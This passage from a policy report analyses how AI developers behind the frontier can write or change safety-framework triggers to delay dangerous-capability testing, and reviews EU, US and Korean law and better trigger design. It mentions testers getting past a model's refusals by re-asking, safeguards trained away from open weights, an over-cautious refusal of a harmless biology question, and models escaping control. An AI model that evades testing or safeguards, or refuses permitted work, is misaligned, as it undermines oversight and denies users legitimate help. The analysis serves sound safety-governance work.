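Under a relative trigger, a follower can put off testing forever without breaking its policy or hiding a score, as long as it improves at the same pace as the leaders. Fixed triggers and reference-model triggers eventually take effect unless the company changes the clause.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose the best model in the world scores 100 on some index of capability today, and the frontier rises by 20 points a year. After t years it stands at 100 + 20t. A follower is nine months behind, so its best model scores what the frontier scored nine months earlier:

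100 + 20(t − 0.75) = 85 + 20t

Suppose also that any model scoring 130 or more can give serious help with a biological or cyber attack. The frontier reaches 130 after 1.5 years and the follower after 2.25.

If the follower has promised to start testing once its model comes within five points of the frontier, it never starts, because the gap stays at 15 points. When its model becomes dangerous, the frontier is at 145 and the company still fully complies with its policy.

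With a fixed trigger at 100 points, the follower has to test after nine months, which is 18 months before its model becomes dangerous. With a reference-model trigger, the date depends on the strongest outside model that somebody has tested and found safe. If that model scores 120, the follower loses its exemption after 21 months, which is six months before its own model becomes dangerous.

A follower L years behind a frontier that gains g points a year has a gap of g × L points, and a relative trigger takes effect only if that gap is no larger than the clause's margin. A fixed trigger at K points takes effect (130 − K) / g years before the danger, whatever the lag. The same formula works for a reference-model trigger, with the best cleared score in place of K. The last four columns of the table give years from today.

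| Lag | Points gained per year | Relative trigger, 5-point margin | Fixed trigger at 100 | Reference model at 120 | Follower reaches 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 20 | Never | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 4 months | 20 | Never | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.83 |
| 3 months | 20 | Already in force | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 9 months | 40 | Never | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 9 months | 10 | Never | 0.75 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
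| 9 months | 5 | Already in force | 0.75 | 4.75 | 6.75 |

With a steady lag, a relative trigger applies either from the first day or never, regardless of how dangerous the follower's model is. Faster progress makes the trigger less likely to apply, because a nine-month lag then produces a larger gap in points. Evaluators measured lags of roughly three and a half to eight months for leading open-weight models in 2026. At 20 points a year, those lags would be gaps of about 6 to 13 points, so even those developers would stay outside a five-point margin.

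The warning time from the other two triggers doesn't depend on the lag, but it shrinks as progress speeds up. At 40 points a year, the reference-model trigger gives the company only three months' warning. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, not counting the time to design it and recruit 153 people, so a company that hadn't prepared a trial in advance would probably finish too late.

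AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. A follower that is catching up will eventually set off a relative trigger, but it has to catch up quickly for this to help. If the follower in the example gains 22 points a year against the frontier's 20, its model becomes dangerous after about two years but comes within five points of the frontier only after five years. It would need to gain almost 26 points a year for the trigger to take effect in time. A stall at the frontier could also set off the trigger, since the follower would then close ten points in six months.

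The other triggers can fail too. A fixed trigger at 100 comes too late if the danger begins at 95, and a reference-model trigger depends on the accuracy of the outside test. If somebody wrongly clears a model that scores 135, the follower stays exempt until three months after its own model has become dangerous. That mistake is less likely now that developers clear few of their strongest models.

### Whether the follower's model adds any risk

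When the follower's model reaches 130, the leaders have had models at that level for nine months. The follower can fairly question how much difference its own model makes, since anyone who wanted help with an attack could have used a stronger one. This argument about marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline, is the best defence of a relative trigger.

The argument has respectable support. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends only lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation and self-governance, for open releases well below the frontier. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models have closed the gap with the frontier. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how well AI systems find and exploit software flaws, provides some evidence for Uren's claim. It reports that one open-weight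 model was indistinguishable from a restricted model four months after selected partners got access to the restricted one.

Leading companies use the argument as well. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks considered marginal risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. G42's presumption is a different argument because it relies on comparison with a model that somebody has found to be safe, whereas the marginal-risk argument relies on comparison with one that may already be dangerous.

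The weak point is the assumption that attackers can use the stronger model. Leading companies can filter requests to their best models and ban users, and they offer some models only to vetted partners. None of this is possible once a model's weights are public. So the first developer to publish the weights of a model at 130 may add a lot of risk, even though it is nine months behind, while the fifth may add very little.

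*Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) includes a small comparison in which a weaker model was more useful than a stronger one. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds to answer a harmless question about preparing clinical samples. A version of DeepSeek V4 Pro answered it in three and a half minutes for five cents, and a molecular biologist graded its report at 85%. One question with one grader is too little to count as an evaluation, and the refusal was clearly a mistake. But attackers, too, can only use the answers a model actually gives, whatever its benchmark scores.

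According to Williams and colleagues, even if two rival models were equally capable, lowering one model's safeguards to the other's level would leave the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers knew about the riskier model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. An attacker could, for example, use a strong closed model for the innocent-looking parts of a job and an open-weight model for the parts the closed one refuses.

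The argument is weaker still for harms that involve no attacker, because the existence of a more capable model doesn't make other models less likely to cause them. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping their developers' control, releasing both nearly doubles the chance that at least one escapes. With ten such models, the chance is about 9.6%.

A cheaper model can also increase risk without adding any new capability. AISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, an older closed model of similar cyber ability, on tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, the tasks cost an average of $12.50 with Opus and $0.28 with DeepSeek. A criminal could therefore attack about 45 times as many targets for the same money.

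Even where the defence succeeds, it depends on test results, so a company that has run no tests can't make it. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows how to make it properly. Meta tested its coding model on biology and chemistry, using public benchmarks, private tests of knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses, and private tests close to actual weapons work. The model scored at or below the level of three comparable open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, and Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add catastrophic risk.

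OpenAI's 2025 policy sets similar conditions. OpenAI may relax a safeguard if a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must rigorously confirm this, announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Stelling and colleagues point out that if one company lowers its standards, the baseline falls for every company that measures itself against rivals. Their examples are Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, none of which is a follower. Followers' triggers make the problem worse because a follower may skip testing when the leaders' models are stronger, and a leader may then relax its safeguards because the follower has released a capable model with weaker safeguards. Both companies would be acting within their policies. But Stelling and colleagues also cite the Frontier Model Forum's concern that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful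 companies if their competitors press ahead.

Small increases in risk also add up. Suppose every company accepts any release that raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by less than 0.1 percentage points over the models already available. Thirty releases that each add 0.09 points would raise the chance by 2.7 points without any company breaking its rule. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its January edition, calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and advises companies or regulators to set a stable level of tolerable risk before they measure marginal risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes comparing each open-weight release with earlier ones as a "slippery slope".

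The remedy is a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, as METR quotes it, explicitly uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. By that standard, a follower's model at 130 is dangerous no matter how many others reached that level first.

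### What tests of open-weight models have found

None of the four followers has a known published dangerous-capability result. The best evidence comes from other developers behind the frontier, mostly those with open-weight models.

Kimi K3 is close to a real case of the worked example. When UK AISI / CAISI tested it in July 2026, it was well behind the leaders. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws. On the 32-step simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, so a relative trigger with a margin of five steps would not have applied.

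K3 completed the entire attack in one of its ten runs. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network. The simulation was easier than most real targets because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a path deliberately built through the network. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Four closed models had already completed the attack, but the institutes tested the American models without safeguards that the public versions have.

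On the 70 short cyber tasks that AISI used, GLM-5.2 matched the leading models of four months earlier at every difficulty level, including the eight tasks for experts with at least ten years' experience. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers overcame this by asking again.

These results differ markedly from those of 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found no model past its early-warning line for cyber attacks. For biological and chemical weapons, it could not rule out that most of the models were past the line, and it found that many had extensive hazardous knowledge and inadequate safeguards.

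The newer evidence on biology is thin. In the comparison on preparing clinical samples, Claude Opus 5 did answer the question and scored 75%, ten points below the version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. But one harmless question can't show how much either model would help with a weapon. Refusal rates don't show it either. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, the company's first open-weight model, refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests, but someone with the weights may be able to train that behaviour away.

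OpenAI ran a more demanding test when it retrained gpt-oss to try to make it as dangerous as possible. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the retrained model still performed worse than o3, a closed model below OpenAI's High threshold for biology. That result doesn't cover the stronger open-weight models that came later, and a follower would need to repeat the test on its own model.

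Hong and colleagues also found that a model's knowledge doesn't translate directly into a novice's success in the lab. So the biological evidence neither shows nor rules out that followers' models have reached a level like 130. A trigger based on general capability could also miss specialised biological models, which are smaller than leading language models and usually have open weights, according to UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

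### Other ways out of the clause

A company whose trigger is about to take effect can change it. In the worked example, a company that raises its fixed threshold from 100 to 125 cuts its warning from 18 months to three. If it keeps raising the threshold by ten points every six months, the fixed trigger becomes a relative one, and the company may never have to test.

Larger companies have already changed their policies at convenient moments. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a final framework with no such thresholds that August. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. They found no clear public justification for the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI had learned something or was avoiding an obligation.

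Anthropic was more open when, in February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It published its reasoning at length, which lets outsiders judge the change but doesn't restore the protection. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still recommends that Anthropic reverse the change.

Removing a whole category of risk is simpler than moving a threshold, and Naver removed loss of control in 2026. A company can also leave a category out from the start. G42's thresholds cover biology and cyber, so a G42 model that became very good at automating AI research would not reach either threshold through that ability. Companies seldom explain such omissions, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for doing so in the SaferAI study.

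If the trigger depends on a public release, the company can avoid it by not releasing the model. Customers then can't misuse the model, but staff can still use it to speed up AI research, and thieves can still steal its weights. Magic, for example, could use an unreleased model to automate AI research without setting off its deployment trigger, though its 50% trigger would still apply.

Finally, a company can let the trigger take effect and then run a weak test. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of completing a simulated attack, as Kimi K3's results suggest. If the company runs the attack once, there is a 90% chance that the model fails. With ten runs, there is still a 35% chance that it fails every time. The company needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success, which would cost about $1,300 at the $46 a run that AISI estimated for GLM-5.2. A company whose policy doesn't specify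 the number of runs could stop after one and truthfully report that its model failed.

### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of what the four companies have promised. They used 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted groups. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and gave less credit for "may" than for "will". Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

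| | Anthropic (highest overall) | G42 | Median of the twelve | Magic | Naver | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 34% | 24% | 18% | 11% | 10% | 8% |
| Identifying risks | 26% | 17% | 16% | 12% | 7% | 7% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 18% | 17% | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 24% | 21% | 8% | 8% | 12% |
| Governance | 49% | 38% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 7% |

G42 ranked third of the twelve companies, ahead of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, helped by its risk committee and its promise of annual external audits. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so its score deserves some caution. Magic, Naver and Cohere took the bottom three places. The low scores partly reflect the standard, which Stelling and colleagues describe as aspirational. A company that adopted, for each criterion, the best commitment made by any of the twelve would still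 score only 51%.

The study also acknowledges that it graded published frameworks rather than what companies do, so a company with good private practices but a thin document scores badly, and one with detailed promises scores well even if it breaks them. The grading involved judgement, although several researchers reviewed it and the study gives reasons for each score. Small differences in score mean little, and the study gives two figures for G42's governance, 38% in the tables and 42% in the discussion.

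The main limitation here is that the scores measure whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Naver scored 90% for its commitment on how often to evaluate its models, although the schedule covered only frontier systems and Naver had no rule for deciding which systems qualified.

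## Whether the law requires testing anyway

A company whose own framework lets it put off testing indefinitely may still have to test under a statute. That depends on whether the company offers its model where the law applies, whether the model meets the law's technical condition, whether the company is large enough to be covered, and what the law requires of covered companies.

| Law | Trigger | Who decides | Main duty | Date |
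|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Capabilities level with the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | The company notifies, and the European Commission can overrule it | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations, plus revenue over $500 million for most duties | The company applies the figures | Publish and follow a safety framework | 1 January 2026 |
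| New York RAISE Act | The same | The company applies the figures, and the attorney general can sue | The same | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Status as a large frontier developer | Needs checking in the statute | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Start of 2027 |
| Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ operations, apparently with two further conditions | The company reports to the science ministry | Assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life | 22 January 2026 |

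### The EU: a relative test with a public referee

The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a class that includes any model with "high-impact capabilities". *Recital 111*, part of the Act's introduction reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. On its own, this definition would be a relative trigger with a margin of zero, like the Seoul definition of frontier AI, and a developer that stayed nine months behind the frontier would never meet it.

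But the Act also has a fixed trigger. The Commission presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The EU amended the Act in 2026, mainly to deal with missing standards and delays in setting up national regulators, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The amendment didn't change the threshold, which is still 10²⁵ in the text as of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*.

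The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Since developers plan their computing power in advance, the deadline can fall before training has finished. The company may argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It can base this argument on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

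A follower can therefore make the same argument under the law as in its own framework, that its model is too far behind the leaders to need the full requirements. At Magic and G42, the company's own staff judge whether the trigger applies, but under the law the developer has to persuade a public authority, the Commission. If the evidence is too weak, the Commission must reject the argument and treat the model as posing systemic risk.

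Staying below 10²⁵ doesn't guarantee an exemption either. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a less advanced model may pose systemic risks through factors such as its reach or scaffolding (the software built around it). A company can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation only after six months, and only with new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, which is the first place to check for a follower's model.

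The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists the resulting duties: evaluating the model, testing it against adversaries, assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model from theft and misuse. These duties include the most direct testing requirement in any of the five laws.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model, order a company to reduce the model's risks, fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or have the model withdrawn. The Commission says in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that it prefers to start with technical discussions. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. In April, *AI model providers'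 outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute in the coming months. A unit of that size will presumably examine the leading developers first.

The Act applies to companies outside the EU that place models on the EU market, according to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026). IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* says the Act doesn't cover models that a company uses only for research and development before placing them on the market. A developer that used a powerful unreleased model to automate its own research could therefore remain outside the Act.

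The 10²⁵ figure may also rise. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher one to ease the burden on local firms. Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". If the Commission raised the figure every time the leading developers moved ahead, a developer that trailed them by a steady margin could stay below it for years.

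### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

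New York's RAISE Act originally defined large developers by their spending on computing power. It now uses the same revenue test as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

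In New York, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe in detail how the company sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, and manages risks from using its models internally. When the company deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

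The Act doesn't specify any test, however, so a large developer might try to write a frontier-proximity trigger into the framework the law requires. The attorney general could object that such a clause doesn't assess whether the model is dangerous, but it's uncertain whether that objection would succeed. Readers would at least see that the published summary contained no test results.

The law does make the company's promises legally binding. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own framework and up to $3 million for each later one. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. If Magic became a large frontier developer and kept its halt clause, it could be fined for ignoring that clause.

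A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has much less to do. It must report serious incidents and publish a transparency report with each new model. According to ZwillGen, the transparency report covers such things as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The company could therefore complete it without testing for dangerous capabilities. New York also forbids any frontier developer to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the main penalty clause covers only large developers.

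New York's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer behind the frontier therefore can't use this exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer. New York has in effect chosen a baseline without modern AI, which rules out one version of the marginal-risk argument.

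Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a company had measured its trigger properly, which outsiders usually can't do. The compute and revenue conditions that define a large developer need to be checked in the Illinois statute, because similar laws can define the term differently, as New York's did before its amendment.

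### Korea

Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The safety duties apply to "high-performance" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

The compute figure may not be enough by itself. BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026), a software industry group's comments on draft rules, lists two more conditions. The system must use state-of-the-art technology, and it must risk a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. If all three conditions are necessary, a follower above 10²⁶ could still argue that its technology was no longer state of the art. That would make the trigger relative again, and vaguer than the EU's.

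A company that meets the conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor incidents, and submit the results to the science minister. The draft rules count all computing related to training, including fine-tuning and data preparation. They also cover a company that changes another developer's model substantially enough to bring it into scope. BSA, whose members include Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI, objects that such a company would have to assess training it never saw, while the original developer might have no duties. The objection is fair, but without some such rule nobody would be responsible for the finished model.

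Enforcement has started leniently. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the ministry had promised to suspend fines temporarily. BSA expects a government study group to review whether cumulative compute is still the right measure.

The law has a separate category for "high-impact" AI, based on how people use a system. It requires measures such as human oversight and a plan to protect users. Naver adopted this category in its 2026 framework, so the company could follow the high-impact rules without testing for loss of control.

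### Applying the tests to the four companies

The compute conditions are the easiest to estimate. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

A 32-billion-parameter model, the size of G42's K2 Think and Naver's HyperCLOVA X SEED Think, would need to be trained on about 52 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations and 520 trillion to reach 10²⁶. For a model of that size, 52 trillion tokens would be a lot of text, and 520 trillion is implausible. Either company may have trained a larger model.

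Cohere's Command A+ has 218 billion parameters. If every token used all of them, training would reach the EU figure of 10²⁵ operations after about 7.6 trillion tokens and the American and Korean figure of 10²⁶ after about 76 trillion. If each token used only some of them, as in many recent models, reaching either figure would take more tokens. Command A+ could therefore be above or below the EU figure but is probably below the American and Korean one.

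Magic's largest reported run cost about $4 million. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, that would buy two million chip-hours. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the EU figure. The price and speed are assumptions, and newer chips could raise the total considerably, but the run would have to be more than 30 times larger to reach 10²⁶ operations.

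Revenue and sales by country are harder to estimate, and the table marks them as unverified where they still need checking against accounts, contracts or the company's answers.

| | Training compute | Revenue over $500 million | Market presence | Signed EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | Probably below 10²⁵ | Unverified | Unverified; its 2026 results did not launch a product | No |
| G42 | Unverified; K2 Think probably below 10²⁵ | Unverified; affiliates' revenue counts in California and New York | K2 Think's weights are public; other sales unverified | No |
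| Naver | Unverified; SEED Think probably below 10²⁵ | Unverified, but very likely | Korea; EU and US sales unverified | No |
| Cohere | Unverified; Command A+ could be above 10²⁵ | Unverified | Command A+'s weights are public; other sales unverified | Yes |

On these estimates, the law does not clearly require any of the four to run dangerous-capability evaluations. Magic is the most striking case because its voluntary clause would very probably apply to a model that is too small for the American and Korean thresholds, and probably for the EU presumption as well. The clause would apply once the company's new base model exceeded 50% on LiveCodeBench, which is very likely after further training.

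The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Cohere among the signatories, which can use the voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter is relevant only to companies with systemic-risk models, so signing doesn't mean that Cohere tests for weapons risks. But if training Command A+ took more than 10²⁵ operations, Cohere had to notify the Commission and, unless it rebutted the presumption that the model poses systemic risk, would have to assess severe risks that its own framework leaves out. The code allows lighter evaluation of some models, but Cohere would still have to assess those risks.

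The code is optional, but the Act binds any company that places a qualifying model on the EU market, so the other three companies' absence from the list does not exempt them from it.

### How a capable model stays below the line

Compute thresholds are based on how much computation went into training a model, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. For example, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 have almost the same capability score, but by Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 would be above all the compute thresholds and Kimi K2.5 would be below all of them.

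Suppose a dangerous model takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better methods cut that requirement to a third of its previous level each year. A later developer could build an equally capable model with less than 10²⁶ operations after about eight months, and with less than 10²⁵ after two years and nine months. More dangerous models can therefore fall below a fixed compute threshold as time passes, even while growing budgets push more developers above it.

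Distillation is a quicker route. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model picks up much of the large one's skill without repeating its training. Suppose training the large model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, generating the answers took 4 × 10²³, and training the small model on them took 3 × 10²⁴. The small model's total, including the operations used to generate the answers, is about a third of the EU figure. If the answers came from another company's model, the follower never had to train a large one.

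New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing power, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. The amended definition has no such provision. It counts the original training run and any later changes to the same model. A distilled model is normally a different model from its teacher, so the teacher's training probably doesn't count.

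The law is less clear about fine-tuning. In New York, a company that only uses other developers' models or builds applications on them is not a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But because the definition adds later training to the original run, a company that heavily retrained an open-weight model already above 10²⁶ might count as a frontier developer.

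The EU handles these cases best, because the Commission can designate an efficient or distilled model based on its capabilities. But somebody has to notice the model first, and a small model from a little-known developer could be on the market for months before anyone tested it thoroughly.

### Why legislators used compute and revenue anyway

Compute is a practical threshold because a company can calculate it before training begins and know early whether the law will apply. The company also can't lower the number by choosing a harder benchmark or testing half-heartedly. A capability test would be closer to what legislators care about, but even careful evaluators can disagree by months about how far behind a single model is, as their estimates for GLM-5.2 showed. Korea also considered foreign practice, including the American figure of 10²⁶, which at least makes compliance simpler for companies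 that sell in both countries.

The revenue condition protects small companies from costs they could hardly afford, such as the uplift trials and outside reviewers that a serious evaluation needs. Politics strongly influenced the exact figure. According to the California State Assembly's bill analysis, *SB 53*, the bill's sponsors raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits to address opponents' concerns.

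Revenue is a poor measure of danger, though. A well-funded start-up with almost no sales can train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and still have no duty to publish and follow a framework. Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a company whose annual revenue passed $500 million in March 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028. If it were four months behind the frontier, its next models could overtake today's frontier before the duty began.

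## How to write a trigger that takes effect in time

The law may not apply to a follower until its models are already dangerous, so the follower's own clause has to require testing before then. METR's draft framework for pre-frontier developers is the most useful text to work from. METR offers it only as an example and leaves blanks for the scores, the auditor and the people responsible, so a company that copied it without filling them in would have promised very little. METR also warns that the draft's stricter measures may not be adequate for laboratories building the most advanced models.

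Under METR's draft, tests that need few resources apply immediately. More resource-intensive tests begin once a model reaches a set score for either general capability or a hazardous field, or has had special training on chemical or biological data.

### What to test from the first day

The cheap tests can measure only general ability, or particular dangers as well. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) relies on general benchmarks for six abilities that Microsoft considers precursors to dangerous ones: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, autonomy and tool use, and advanced software engineering. Microsoft calls this the most useful early warning currently available, but intends to move towards testing for the dangers directly.

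METR's draft already does this, with inexpensive benchmarks in biology, cyber offence and AI research alongside the general ones. This is the better choice for a follower, because a few more benchmarks cost little and a general score would not have shown that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber than overall.

The timing of tests matters as much as the choice of tests, because one stage of training can transform a model, as it did when DeepSeek turned a base model into R1. Microsoft screens its models during and after pretraining, after further training, and before deployment. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written mainly for companies following the EU's code of practice, has more checkpoints, including each doubling of effective compute, the end of each later training phase, and the moments before the company gives the model new tools or lets new teams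 use it. The last two checkpoints would cover a model that a company uses only internally.

However, a follower should not copy Microsoft's rule on which models to screen. Microsoft screens any model that falls under the frontier provisions of laws such as the EU, California and New York acts, and any model that it fine-tunes with more than a third of the compute used to train the base model. Magic's largest reported training run was probably too small to fall under any of those provisions, so a company like Magic could adopt Microsoft's rule and never screen the models it trains from scratch.

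### Where to set the scores

METR suggests setting the general scores below the frontier of early 2024, and a model has to stay under all of them. This is safer than using an average. OpenAI's o1-mini scored only 7.6% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, against 39.0% for GPT-4o. In an average, that low score could have hidden o1-mini's programming ability, which was good enough to pass Magic's threshold.

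Companies have tried relative definitions too. In Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), a model had "frontier capabilities" if it was significantly beyond the existing frontier in one of the six abilities, or beyond it in most of them. A follower would never meet that definition. The 2026 version still reserves the deeper assessment for models with frontier capabilities but no longer defines the term, and the change log doesn't list the deletion. METR's earlier *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* covers models comparable to the leading models of the top 5 to 15 AI companies. That would include more followers, but the sixteenth company could stay exempt however dangerous its models became.

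A fixed score avoids this and makes it easier to choose a benchmark. Microsoft uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, because it needs to tell the best models apart. A trigger set at 50% only requires a benchmark that separates models scoring around 50%, so LiveCodeBench still works even though the top models score close to the maximum.

By late 2026, though, the performance level of early 2024 is a very low bar. A model that runs on a laptop can match the best programming scores of that time, so nearly every serious follower would have to start full testing immediately. A company that wants a later trigger needs evidence that the later level is safe. The best available evidence is a thorough test of a stronger model, such as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b. Because that model's weights are public, a follower can run it on the same benchmarks with the same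 settings, subtract a margin from its scores, and write the results into its framework as fixed thresholds.

The hazard scores also need low triggers. For biology, METR's draft gives reference results from BioLP-bench, which tests how well a model understands laboratory protocols. The average expert scored 38.4%, o1 33% and GPT-4o 20%. METR would put the trigger well below all three scores. This margin is necessary because, as METR notes in its earlier draft, such scores don't map clearly to real-world harm.

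European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) likewise requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, failed safeguards and improvements after the assessment. None of these documents says how many points that should be. For a trigger based on a cleared model, a simple calculation is:

margin = 2 × standard error + yearly gain × time needed for the evaluation

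On a test with 100 questions, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of up to about seven points. If the company's models gain 20 points a year and a full evaluation takes three months, the margin should be about 20 points, which covers two standard errors (14 points) and three months of gains (5 points). That margin won't cover a jump like DeepSeek's, so the company also has to test after every stage.

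Models trained on biological data need a separate rule. The rule in METR's draft covers any model trained on more biological data than a typical language model, which leaves room for argument. A percentage threshold would be clearer, but it should apply to each stage of training separately. Fine-tuning data is tiny compared with pretraining data, so a developer could fine-tune a model entirely on virology papers without noticeably changing the biological share of its total training data.

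### When another model's test can stand in

The EU code allows a company to skip some work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Its conditions, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, are much more careful than G42's. They apply to one systemic risk at a time. A model can serve as a "safe reference model" if:

- it went on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the code's full risk assessment and mitigation process, with the finding that its systemic risks are acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report on it;
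- the company has sufficient visibility into its characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, which the code assumes for the company's own models and for models where the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights; and
- there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

The new model is similarly safe or safer if:

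- after identifying the risks, the company does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm;
- the new model's scores are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error, on relevant and at least state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks of both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk, though the company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk; and
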